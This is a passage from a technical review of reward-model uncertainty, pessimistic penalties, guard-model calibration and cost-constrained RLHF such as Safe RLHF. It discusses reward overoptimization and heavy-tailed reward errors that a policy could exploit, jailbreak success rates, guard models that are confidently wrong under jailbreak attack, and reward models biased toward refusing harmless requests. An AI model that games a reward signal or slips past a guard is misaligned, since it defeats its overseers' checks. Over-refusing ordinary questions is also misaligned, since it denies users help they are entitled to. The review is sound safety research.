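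Scoring each reply by its average over the sampled reward functions gave a jailbreak rate of 28.3 percent. Using the 10th percentile instead gave a rate of 27.8 percent, a net change of one prompt out of 187. Helpfulness accuracy fell from 67.5 to 50.4 percent, which is about chance.

The jailbreak rate would be expected to stay unchanged, as it did, if the harmful replies are controversial rather than unfamiliar. The posterior is computed on the assumption that one reward function lies behind all the choices. More comparisons narrow it around a single function, even if that function is a compromise between two objectives and no annotator was using it.

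The loss of helpfulness accuracy is harder to explain. If the posterior were narrow, the 10th percentile would rank replies much as the average does. The spread must have been wide enough to change the ranking of ordinary replies, but it didn't identify the harmful ones. The researchers subtracted the median from the sampled rewards but don't report putting the different reward functions on the same scale, so some of the spread may only reflect differences in scale. They also used a less extreme percentile than the 2023 study. The result is therefore evidence against this particular posterior, and weaker evidence against epistemic uncertainty in general as a signal of harm.

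Their own method produces a population of reward functions that fit different groups of annotators. It works as follows:

1. Start with 1,000 random last layers.
2. Shuffle the comparisons and discard every candidate that ranks the first one wrongly. Continue with the next comparison until one candidate remains. If all remaining candidates fail a comparison, skip it.
3. Repeat with new shuffles to fill the next population, then add random noise to the weights.
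4. After 100 generations, draw 100 reward functions at random.

Each shuffle gives priority to different comparisons, so some selected reward functions favor helpfulness and others favor harmlessness. Like σ in the 2023 study, the spread between them represents conflicting views rather than a shortage of data.

This population had a jailbreak rate of 17.6 percent with the average score and 15.0 percent with the 10th percentile, and helpfulness accuracy stayed at about 66 percent. The standard model's jailbreak rate was 25.1 percent, so most of the improvement came before the researchers used the spread. The further drop amounts to five prompts and could be chance. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used the same prompts, base model and preference data as the 2023 study, so the two sets of results are not independent.

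### Safety rules with varied ratings

Newer work links variation in ratings to unreliable safety judgments, but at the level of rules instead of completions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, selected ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination. They had a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters rate the completions in about 70,000 comparisons on each rule, from 0 to 1. For each rule, they then computed the entropy of its ratings:

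H = −Σ p_z log p_z

where p_z is the share of completions that received rating z. Entropy is zero when all ratings are the same and highest when the ratings are evenly spread.

Rules with higher entropy were less accurate at identifying the completion that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on PKU-SafeRLHF combined with HH-RLHF. These values come from only ten rules, but the correlation was −0.89 in another test with 20 rules and a smaller rating model.

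*ENCORE*, published in 2026, used the finding to build a reward model with one head per rule, weighting each head in proportion to e^(−H/2). The model ranked 88.5 percent of RewardBench's safety comparisons correctly, compared with 85.5 percent when all rules had equal weight. Most of the gain came from questions that a model should not answer, one of the five groups of comparisons, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9 percent. Accuracy changed by at most two points in each of the other groups.

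This entropy describes how a rule's ratings vary over the whole dataset, not uncertainty about a single completion. Each rule therefore has the same weight for every completion, and the method can't flag any individual completion as uncertain.

A rule can have high entropy and still be reliable. Suppose half the completions are harmful. A rule that rates every harmful completion 0 and every harmless one 1 is perfect, yet its entropy is log 2, or 0.69. A rule that rates everything 1 is useless, but its entropy is zero, so it would get 59 percent of the weight if these were the only two rules. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely in practice, and their correlations suggest that such cases were rare among the rules they chose. A developer with different rules would have to check this again.

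### Uncertainty in harm classifiers

Harm classifiers, often called guard models, estimate the probability p that a text is harmful. Their uncertainty is highest when p is near 0.5 and low when p is near 0 or 1. A clear request for help with a murder and a request for a cake recipe should therefore both have low uncertainty, and a flag based only on uncertainty would let both through.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla prompts, uses separate thresholds for harm and uncertainty. It refuses a prompt whose estimated probability of being unsafe is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if the uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the highest class probability, is at least 0.45. A prompt with a 0.95 probability of being unsafe has an uncertainty of at most 0.05, so the guard refuses it only because of the harm threshold.

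A guard can also be uncertain because the completion isn't finished. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, stopped a language model after its first few tokens, sampled 16 continuations and calculated the share that a judge model labeled unsafe. They trained a guard to predict this share from the language model's output probabilities. After ten tokens, the guard limited the success rate of six jailbreak attacks to at most 1 percent. Unlike uncertainty about the reward, this uncertainty disappears once the completion is finished, because it is about what the model will write next.

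Classifiers are often confidently wrong about finished text. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, October 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. Several guards made most of their predictions with more than 90 percent confidence, and even the best had an average calibration error above 10 percentage points. Calibration was worse under jailbreak attacks. On jailbreak prompts, a guard called WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9 points, despite an F1 score, which accounts for both missed harms and false alarms, of 92.8 percent.

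Later work found that overconfidence is easy to correct but that correcting it doesn't reveal more errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general language models and four guards on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. For the general models, temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but didn't change which items would be sent to human review.

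Hu also compared ways of ranking the general models' mistakes. To score each ranking, Hu sorted the items from most to least confident, calculated the error rate among the most confident 1 percent, 2 percent and so on, and averaged these rates. A lower score is better, and a random order would on average score the model's overall error rate. The last column shows the scores from ranking items by how well five sampled answers from the same model agree.

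| Model | Overall error rate | Ranked by token probability | Ranked by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.136 | 0.048 | 0.115 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.173 | 0.082 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.205 | 0.096 | 0.190 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.255 | 0.137 | 0.232 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.322 | 0.246 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.464 | 0.300 | 0.427 |

Agreement among the model's five yes-or-no answers was only 6 to 15 percent better than a random order, while the probability of the chosen answer was 24 to 65 percent better. One reason may be that five answers can split in only three ways (5–0, 4–1 or 3–2), which leaves many ties. Agreement can therefore be a poor guide to mistakes about harm even when the same model has a better signal. The result doesn't apply directly to ensembles, because repeated answers from one model differ from the scores of separately trained reward models.

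The OLMo classifier confidently labeled harmful items as harmless. It missed 54 percent of harmful items overall and 94 percent of those from the BeaverTails benchmark. Yet it had the lowest overall calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, because it was well calibrated on harmless items. When Hu set aside the less confident half of its decisions, its error rate fell only from 32.2 to 24.7 percent, while Gemma's fell from 17.3 to 8.4 percent.

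A separate model can find more of a guard's mistakes. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) gave GPT-5.4 an input, a guard's verdict on it and ten labelled examples, and asked whether the verdict was correct. They tested this on 13 datasets, taking the examples for each from the other 12. The weakest of three guards was right 58 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 judged that guard's verdicts correctly 84 percent of the time and caught 72 percent of the guard's mistakes.

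For a yes-or-no verdict, however, calling the guard wrong is the same as giving the opposite label. The 84 percent is therefore GPT-5.4's accuracy at recognizing harm when given the guard's verdict. The experiment shows the value of a stronger second judge more than that of an uncertainty estimate. Smaller models that Faulkner and colleagues trained for the task did less well, and there were some mistakes that none of the models they tried detected.

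### When harmful completions are rare

Most of these tests use datasets in which harmful text is common. In ordinary use it may be very rare, and then even a good flag is usually wrong. If a share π of completions is harmful, and the flag has a catch rate t and a false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are right is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1 completion in 10,000 is harmful, and the flag catches 60 percent of harmful completions but is also raised on 5 percent of harmless ones. Among 10 million completions, 1,000 are harmful and the flag catches 600 of them. It is also raised on 499,950 harmless ones, so about 1 in 830 flagged completions is harmful.

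This flag is fairly good. A flagged completion is 12 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. If uncertainty follows Gaussian distributions with equal variance in the harmful and harmless groups, the flag's AUROC is about 0.91. On a benchmark where half the items are harmful, 92 percent of its flags would be correct. If only 1 in 10,000 completions were harmful, the flag would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.006 percent for half its flags to be correct while still catching 60 percent of harmful completions.

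Suppose each flagged completion goes to a slower check that catches 90 percent of harmful completions and wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless ones, with errors independent of the flag's. The check would catch 540 of the 1,000 harmful completions and wrongly mark about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 1 in 10 of the completions it marks would be harmful. Running it on all 10 million completions would catch 900 harmful ones, 360 more, but use 20 times as much compute.

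Hu gives a formula for the average cost of errors, in units of one false alarm:

R = (1 − π)f + πλ(1 − t)

where λ is how many false alarms one missed harm is worth. At the rates above, using the flag costs less than having no flag only if λ is above about 830. A missed set of instructions for poisoning someone may well be worth more than 830 extra automatic checks. It is less obvious that it is worth refusing 830 harmless requests. With a pessimistic penalty, the false alarms are harmless completions that the policy learns to avoid.

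Rarity also makes the catch rate difficult to measure. Estimating a catch rate of 60 percent to within 10 points takes about 92 harmful completions. If 1 in 10,000 completions is harmful, finding that many means labelling about 920,000. Researchers therefore collect harmful examples on purpose, and the measured catch rate applies in practice only if these resemble the harmful completions that a policy produces. The 187 jailbreak pairs are a special case, because the researchers kept only prompts that one chatbot handled safely and the other did not, and because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in the replies. If annotators overlook the danger in a friendly paragraph about two drugs, their labels don't conflict, and ranking by a low quantile of the predicted scores does little to lower the paragraph's position.

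## Whether pessimism about reward also reduces rare harms

Pessimistic penalties have reduced overoptimization in many experiments, but that does not settle whether they also make harmful completions rarer. The argument that they should has four steps:

1. Optimization favors completions that the reward model overrates.
2. Some of these overrated completions are harmful.
3. The reward model is uncertain about the harmful ones, so a penalty lowers their reward.
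4. The policy then writes something safer instead.

The claim about optimization is well supported. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can predict existing labels well and still be a poor training target, because it must also be reliable in the regions that optimization will search for high scores.

Some overrated completions are probably harmful, but how many depends on the prompts. When the task is to summarize Reddit posts, an overrated completion is usually just a bad summary. A policy can also write harmful completions before any training against a reward model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that under a KL penalty, the best policy can still produce every bad output that the starting policy could. Suppose the starting policy writes a harmful completion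 once in 1,000 samples, and the reward model correctly scores it two points below the alternatives. The best policy writes it about once in 55,000 samples with a KL weight of 0.5, and about once in 2,700 with a weight of 2. The reward model makes no scoring error in this example, so a better estimate of its error would not change either figure.

Reward model uncertainty fails to flag a harmful completion when all ensemble members overrate it. Even when uncertainty does flag the completion, the penalty reduces harm only if the replacement is safer.

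### When the alternative is a refusal

Suppose best-of-n has to choose between a refusal and a harmful answer to a dangerous request, and the reward is the mean score minus one standard deviation. Here are two possible cases:

| Case | Completion | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain refusal | Refusal | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Uncertain refusal | Harmful answer | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
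| Unfamiliar harm | Harmful answer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unfamiliar harm | Refusal | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

When the reward model is uncertain about the refusal, the penalty can switch the choice from the refusal to the harmful answer. This could happen if the comparison data contain few refusals but thousands of friendly, well-organized answers that look like the harmful one. The penalty can also switch the choice to the refusal, as intended, when the harmful answer is in an unfamiliar form, such as dangerous instructions written as a poem.

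*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* motivates pessimism with an example in which two options have nearly equal estimated rewards, but the slightly better one is much more uncertain. The case with the uncertain refusal fits this description exactly.

In general, let m be the mean score, u the standard deviation and c the weight of the penalty. Best-of-n chooses the harmful answer over the refusal when

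m_harm − m_refusal > c · (u_harm − u_refusal)

In reinforcement learning with a KL weight of β, the penalty multiplies the odds of the harmful answer relative to the refusal by

e^(−c(u_harm − u_refusal)/β)

With c = 1 and β = 0.5, the penalty makes these odds 3.3 times higher when the refusal is uncertain and about 4 times lower when the harm is unfamiliar. The direction depends only on which completion has the more uncertain score. For the penalty to reduce harm, harmful completions therefore need to be more uncertain than the safe alternatives to the same prompt, not just more uncertain on average.

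The penalty for the same harmful answer can change during training. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) calculates a completion's uncertainty by comparing its reward distribution with those of the policy's most recent completions, so the penalty can vary as those completions change.

One reply is that underrating a good completion does little damage. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained one policy on the lowest score from a five-head reward model and another on the highest, and the first did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks. They suggest that a prompt often has many good answers, so a policy that misses one can find another, but pursuing a bad answer may lead it further and further wrong. This is reasonable for ordinary questions, but for a dangerous request, refusals may be almost the only safe completions. If they all have uncertain scores, the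 policy has no equally safe alternative to find.

### Averages hide rare harms

Most studies judge a penalty by its effect on average quality, which hardly changes when a rare harm appears. If ordinary completions average 0 and a harm scored −10 occurs once in 10,000 completions, the average falls by 0.001. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, a sample needs about 4 million completions before that drop equals two standard errors.

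Counting harmful completions directly is more efficient but still takes many labels. If a researcher finds no harm in 1,000 samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a policy with that rate would produce 1,000 harmless completions about 5 percent of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 harmless samples. To show that a penalty halves such a rate, researchers would need roughly 470,000 labelled completions from each policy, assuming a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. They can use far fewer if they choose prompts that often provoke harm, but the result applies only to those prompts.

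Some studies of pessimism use the word "risk". *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* defines it as the probability that optimization produces a policy with lower true expected reward than the starting policy. Because this definition depends on average reward, a policy can cause more rare harms and still count as an improvement. Suppose training raises the quality of ordinary completions by 0.05 but also raises the rate of harms scored −10 from 1 to 10 in 10,000. The extra harms lower the average by only 0.009, so the new policy counts as better than the old one.

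### What studies of pessimism measured

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) come closer than most studies to measuring harm. The table compares their outcomes with those of other studies. Coste and colleagues measured gold reward.

| Study | Test material | Main outcome |
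|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Summaries and requests for help | Gold reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | General instructions and conversations | Quality as judged by GPT-4 |
| Liu and colleagues | General instructions | Gold reward |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Generated text | Chance of ending below the starting policy's average reward |
| Yu and colleagues | Math and reasoning | Correct answers |
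| Yan and colleagues | Knowledge and reasoning | Benchmark accuracy |
| Dorka | Prompts from HH-RLHF | The reward model's own low quantiles |
| Miao and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness prompts | GPT-4's preferences |

Zhai and colleagues begin their 2024 paper with the problem of toxic and harmful text, but they trained policies only on Reddit summaries and the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. In the summarization task, their penalty eliminated overoptimization and raised the gold reward, while the proxy reward fell. They think the penalty may have discouraged both good and bad unfamiliar completions, and they list excessive caution about good, fairly familiar completions as a limitation. Avoiding unfamiliar completions could make a policy safer if its harmful answers are unfamiliar, or less safe if its refusals are.

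Yan and colleagues combined worst-case optimization with an ordinary reward. Each of their five heads predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and the ordinary reward is the mean from the most confident head. They maximized

λ · (ordinary objective) + (1 − λ) · (worst-case objective)

After 800 training steps on Llama 3 8B, average benchmark accuracy was 2.4 points higher with λ = 0.4 than with the ordinary reward alone, and 2.0 points higher with λ = 0.6. The benchmarks tested subjects such as arithmetic, science and common sense, but did not measure how often the policy helps with dangerous requests.

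Part of this benefit may come from smaller updates. When the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers, performance fell most with a single random reward, less with the lowest of several, and least with a constant reward. Taking the lowest score reduces the spread of rewards. The lowest of five independent Gaussian scores has a standard deviation of about 0.67, compared with 1 for a single score. A smaller spread keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which prevents new harms but doesn't remove those the starting policy already produces.

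Dorka reports that risk-aware training led to fewer extremely negative completions. The reward model predicts 19 quantiles of a completion's reward, and the training reward is the average of −e^(−λr) over these quantiles r, which gives low values extra weight. Compared with a policy trained on the expected reward, the risk-aware policy had higher 5th to 25th percentiles and a similar expected reward.

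However, the same reward model supplied both the training reward and the evaluation. If the model overrates a harmful completion at every quantile, that completion improves the measured result. The 5th percentile also refers to the plausible ratings for one completion, not the worst 5 percent of completions. Averaging it over completions hides rare harms, just as averaging the reward does. These 2024 experiments modelled aleatoric uncertainty, so they don't test a penalty for limited data.

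The exponential could give rare harms more weight in the average if the reward model scored them very low. With λ = 1, a completion whose reward is certainly 0 contributes −1 to the average, and one whose reward is certainly −10 contributes about −22,000. If the harm occurs once in 10,000 completions, it lowers the average by 2.2, compared with 0.001 without the exponential. But Dorka's underlying ratings run only from 0 to 1, so the worst completions can't stand out this much unless λ is large.

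### Comparisons on harmlessness prompts

Miao and colleagues tested policies on prompts where harm is likely. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each completion into a representation that keeps information about human preferences and discards as much else as possible. They trained it on both halves of HH-RLHF and trained policies on a roughly even mix of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 then compared these policies' answers with those of policies trained on other rewards.

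InfoRM was compared with every other reward, so its results allow a rough, indirect ranking of the pessimistic rules. The table gives InfoRM's win rate minus its loss rate on harmlessness prompts from HH-RLHF, in percentage points. A lower number means that the other reward did better against InfoRM.

| Policy | Single model | Single model with KL penalty | Ensemble mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted |
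|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.0 | 6.5 | 42.5 | 32.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.7 | −2.2 | 41.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1 | 4.7 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8 | −8.1 | 29.7 | 35.7 | 36.5 |

All three ensemble rules did better than a single reward model without a KL penalty. But pessimism did not consistently improve on the ensemble's mean. Worst-case optimization did better than the mean for the two Llama policies and worse for the other two, while uncertainty-weighted optimization did better only for Llama 2. The pattern was the same on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF.

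A single reward model with a KL penalty did better than every ensemble on the harmlessness prompts but much worse on the helpfulness prompts. Its advantage on harmlessness therefore probably came from staying close to a fairly harmless starting policy.

Miao and colleagues also tested a pessimistic penalty of their own directly, by training InfoRM policies with and without it. The penalty is proportional to

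√((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

where s is the compressed representation of a completion, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of these representations for the starting policy's completions. They prove that, within this representation, the penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning. On harmlessness prompts, the penalized policies won 39, 42 and 35 percent of comparisons with Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, and lost 16, 20 and 20 percent. Their lead was smaller on helpfulness prompts.

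This is fairly good evidence that a pessimistic penalty can improve answers to prompts where harm is likely. But an ordinary KL penalty on InfoRM worked almost as well on those prompts. The new penalty led it by only 4 to 6 points for these three policies, compared with 34 to 44 points on helpfulness prompts.

GPT-4's preferences also don't measure how often any policy wrote something harmful. A policy can win comparisons by giving clearer refusals, or by refusing fewer requests that only sound dangerous. This penalty, like that of Yu and colleagues, is small for harmful answers that resemble what the starting policy usually writes.

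### Refusing too often

The penalty that blocks unfamiliar harmful completions can also cause unnecessary refusals. Suppose the completion with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.9 is instead a correct answer to an unusual chemistry question. The refusal still has the higher penalized reward, 0.3 compared with 0.1, because the formula has no term for harm. Stock refusals may often have this advantage because their wording varies little, so a reward model can learn to score them consistently.

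Miao and colleagues count excessive caution as a form of reward hacking, but their win rates combine it with every other aspect of quality. It needs to be measured separately because a reward model can score refusals above answers almost indiscriminately. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) tested six small reward models trained on harmlessness comparisons. The models chose correctly on 97 to 99.8 percent of the XSTest prompts that should be refused, but on only 3 to 8 percent of those that should be answered. This bias toward refusal arose without an uncertainty penalty. If a penalty were added to such a reward model and harm fell, researchers would need to check that the policy still answered harmless questions.

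*Jev-as-a-Reward* measures both harm and performance on general instructions, though it trains policies on a safety judge's estimate of harm instead of on reward uncertainty. In two Llama runs, this training lowered the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 4 and 15 percent. All 15 saved Llama models trained this way lost to the starting policy on general instructions. Adding a reward for helpfulness reversed this, with win rates of 59 and 53 percent. Studies of uncertainty penalties could also report both measures.

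A system can also use uncertainty to decide when to withhold an answer. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) tested this on malicious prompts, using statistical measures of the language model's own uncertainty. For models trained with human feedback, abstaining from uncertain answers greatly increased the share of safe ones. The method worked poorly for a model trained only on example answers. Abstention only replaces answers with refusals, so it can't turn a refusal into a harmful answer, but it can lead the system to refuse harmless questions.

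### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward model can be accurate almost everywhere and still make a few enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what optimization does with such errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

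e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

They proved that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a high score t, and raise the total probability of completions that score above t to c/t.
2. Reduce the probability of all other completions slightly, in equal proportion.
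3. The average reward then rises by about c or more, because each of the boosted completions scores above t.
4. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)], which approaches zero as t grows.

Suppose the probability of a score above t is t⁻³, and c = 5. With t = 1,000, the divergence is about 0.07, and with t = 100,000 it is about 0.001. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 5 for both values of t.

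With t = 100,000, the policy behaves almost exactly as before, except that 1 completion in 20,000 is one of the extreme ones. If these are harmful and have a true quality of −10, they lower the average true quality by only 0.0005. A small KL divergence and a stable average therefore don't rule out a new, rare harm. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase the divergence along with the reward.

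Their tests suggest that the reward models of the time were not heavy-tailed enough for this to happen. Scores from Starling 7B on 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 looked roughly Gaussian, although its scores on random text were harder to interpret. They also searched for text with an extreme score. A policy that returned the best text they found 1 percent of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and gained only about 0.02 points of reward. But the errors could be heavy-tailed even if the rewards are light-tailed, and 16,000 samples can easily miss a problem that occurs once in 100,000.

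Light tails are not sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues proved that true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed and unbounded. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent. In their counterexample, quality is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. As the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the selected completions falls back to zero, because the highest scores go to mediocre completions with large errors.

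Subtracting c standard deviations would lower the reward of all these mediocre completions by 2c, which could be enough to favor the good completions at moderate scores. But the error has a longer tail than quality does, so a fixed penalty only raises the score above which the mediocre completions dominate.

With an ensemble, the penalty for an extreme error depends on whether the members share it. If one of five members overrates a completion by E points and the others agree with one another, the mean rises by E/5 and the standard deviation is E/√5, or about 0.45E. Subtracting one standard deviation more than cancels the error, however large E is. If all five members share the error, it goes unpenalized because it creates no disagreement between them.

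A Laplace posterior has a different weakness. Its variance describes the likely size of an error, not the actual error on a particular completion. If the variance is correct but the errors follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution, about 1 error in 4,700 is an overestimate of more than 10 standard deviations. Gaussian errors almost never reach that size. Best-of-10,000 sampling would typically produce about two such completions, and a penalty of one or two standard deviations would barely lower their rank.

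Hahami and colleagues suggest using conditional value at risk when the plausible rewards for a single completion are heavy-tailed, which makes estimates of their exact formula unstable. This measure is the average of the lowest rewards in the distribution. With five ensemble members and a cutoff of 40 percent, it is the average of the two lowest scores. Applied to a policy's completions instead, the same measure would reveal rare harms. If 1 completion in 10,000 scores −10, the average of the worst 0.01 percent is −10. But this works only if the scores used for the measurement are low for harmful completions.

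Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. It can also hide important differences, as when a trading agent with bounded rewards ignores the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. Likewise, a lower limit of −5 would give the same reward to a rude reply and to instructions that get someone killed. Developers could cap only the high scores, which would limit how much the policy gains from an overrated completion while preserving the difference between mild and severe harms.

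## Uncertainty about harm itself

Capping a combined reward gives developers little control over severe harm, because the same number also represents helpfulness. They can instead train a separate cost model to rate how harmful a completion is, and assume more harm when that rating is uncertain. Uncertainty about whether an answer is well written then no longer affects the penalty.

### Safe RLHF and its cost model

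*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) introduced the design that the methods below build on. Annotators compared each pair of completions separately for helpfulness and harmfulness, and labelled each completion safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They agreed with one another 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

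The helpfulness choices train an ordinary reward model. For the cost model c, the loss on each pair is

−log σ(c(y₊) − c(y₋)) − log σ(s₊ · c(y₊)) − log σ(s₋ · c(y₋))

where y₊ is the more harmful completion, y₋ is the less harmful one, and s is 1 for a completion labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push unsafe completions above zero and safe ones below it. A cost of zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, whereas an ordinary reward model has no fixed zero.

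Ideally, every completion would have a cost of at most zero. *Safe RLHF* replaces this with a limit on the average, because, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains, the stricter version covers every possible completion and is hard to solve with neural networks. The policy maximizes

E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where d is an adjustable margin. In practice, training maximizes r − λc and raises λ whenever the average cost is over the limit.

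Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca 7B in 2023, adding prompts designed to provoke harm from the second round on. The share of harmful completions on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, according to human annotators. Later work found the method weaker against jailbreaks. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, rated only 22 of 120 Safe RLHF answers to new jailbreak prompts as safe, compared with 106 for their own policy. These ratings favor their policy because they came from the cost model used to train it.

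A limit on the average cost score can permit a lot of harm. If the cost model scores harmless completions at −2 and harmful ones at 8, the average stays at or below zero as long as no more than 20 percent of completions are harmful. Lower scores for harmless completions would let the policy produce even more harmful ones within the same limit.

### Harmless answers with a high cost

Pandit and colleagues also criticize how Safe RLHF trains its cost model. When annotators compare two harmless answers, they must choose one as more harmful, and training raises its cost relative to the other. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels. In their example, one safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and annotators always judge a second safe answer slightly more harmful. With ten comparisons and five labels, the training loss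 is lowest when the second answer's cost is about 0.1, which wrongly marks it as unsafe.

The example doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues give, which includes both safety labels every time a pair appears. Ten comparisons should therefore come with ten labels for the second answer, not five. With ten labels, that answer gets a cost of −0.45, which is still safe. The comparisons make one harmless answer look worse than the other, but they don't necessarily make it count as harmful.

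The cost model still makes mistakes. In Dai and colleagues' tests, it classified 96 percent of completions correctly in the first round and about 85 percent in the next two. Pandit and colleagues report a much worse result on 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF policy. The Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 as safe, while their own cost model classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed with 714 of those. The count of 94 is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' finding that most of their final policy's answers had costs below zero, so differences in the prompts or the setup may explain part of the gap.

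One of the misjudged answers was a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues think the cost model reacts to such words rather than to the answer's meaning. They replaced the model with a classifier trained only on safety labels for 2,500 examples.

### A confidence bound on average cost

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added statistical uncertainty to the cost limit. Their method, High-Confidence RLHF, works as follows:

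1. Train a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on harmfulness comparisons.
2. Divide the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
3. Train a policy to maximize reward while keeping m + K · s ≤ τ, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of its completions' costs, and τ is the highest acceptable average cost.
4. Let the policy answer each of the n prompts in the safety set, and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost, m + t · s/√n. Here t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the accepted probability of error.
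5. Return the policy if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise, return no policy, and let the developer decide whether to go back to the original model.

The multiplier K is larger than t/√n because training checks many versions of the policy against the same data, and one of them could pass by luck with a smaller multiplier. Chittepu and colleagues set K to 4t_B/√B + 2t/√n, where B is the batch size and t_B is the corresponding t-value. They prove that if the mean cost of the sampled completions is normally distributed, the probability of returning a policy whose average cost exceeds τ is at most δ.

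In 30 runs of the procedure on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0, none of the returned policies had an average cost above zero on a large held-out dataset. This is consistent with the guarantee, although 30 successes can't rule out a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. Every policy also passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe policy.

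In a second experiment, they trained one 3-billion-parameter policy with each method at each of five limits. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only High-Confidence RLHF met −9 and −12. GPT-4o mini compared the harmlessness of the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. With a Llama model, High-Confidence RLHF won 46 comparisons against Safe RLHF and lost 29, and with a Qwen model it won 49 and lost 33. Each lead is slightly less than two standard errors.

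The confidence covers only the error from testing a limited number of prompts. Here s is the spread of costs across the policy's completions, not uncertainty about the cost of any one of them. The method treats the cost model as correct, and the experiments use the same cost model to decide whether a policy has failed. If that model assigns a cost of −2 instead of 8 to a dangerous answer about two drugs, a larger safety set only makes the estimate of the wrong average more precise. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts don't change after training, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge may be false if people learn to rephrase harmful requests.

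The limit also applies to average cost, not to the rate of severe harm. Suppose 400 of 4,000 completions are harmful and have a cost of 8, while the rest have a cost of −2. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 3, so the upper bound is −0.94 and the policy passes with a harm rate of 10 percent. Testing the harm rate directly would be more useful, but it would still depend on correctly recognizing the harmful completions.

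Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues had used. The costs therefore have no fixed zero, so a limit of zero no longer separates safe completions from unsafe ones. The criticism of comparisons applies more strongly to their model than to Safe RLHF, because no labels train it to give harmless answers a cost below zero.

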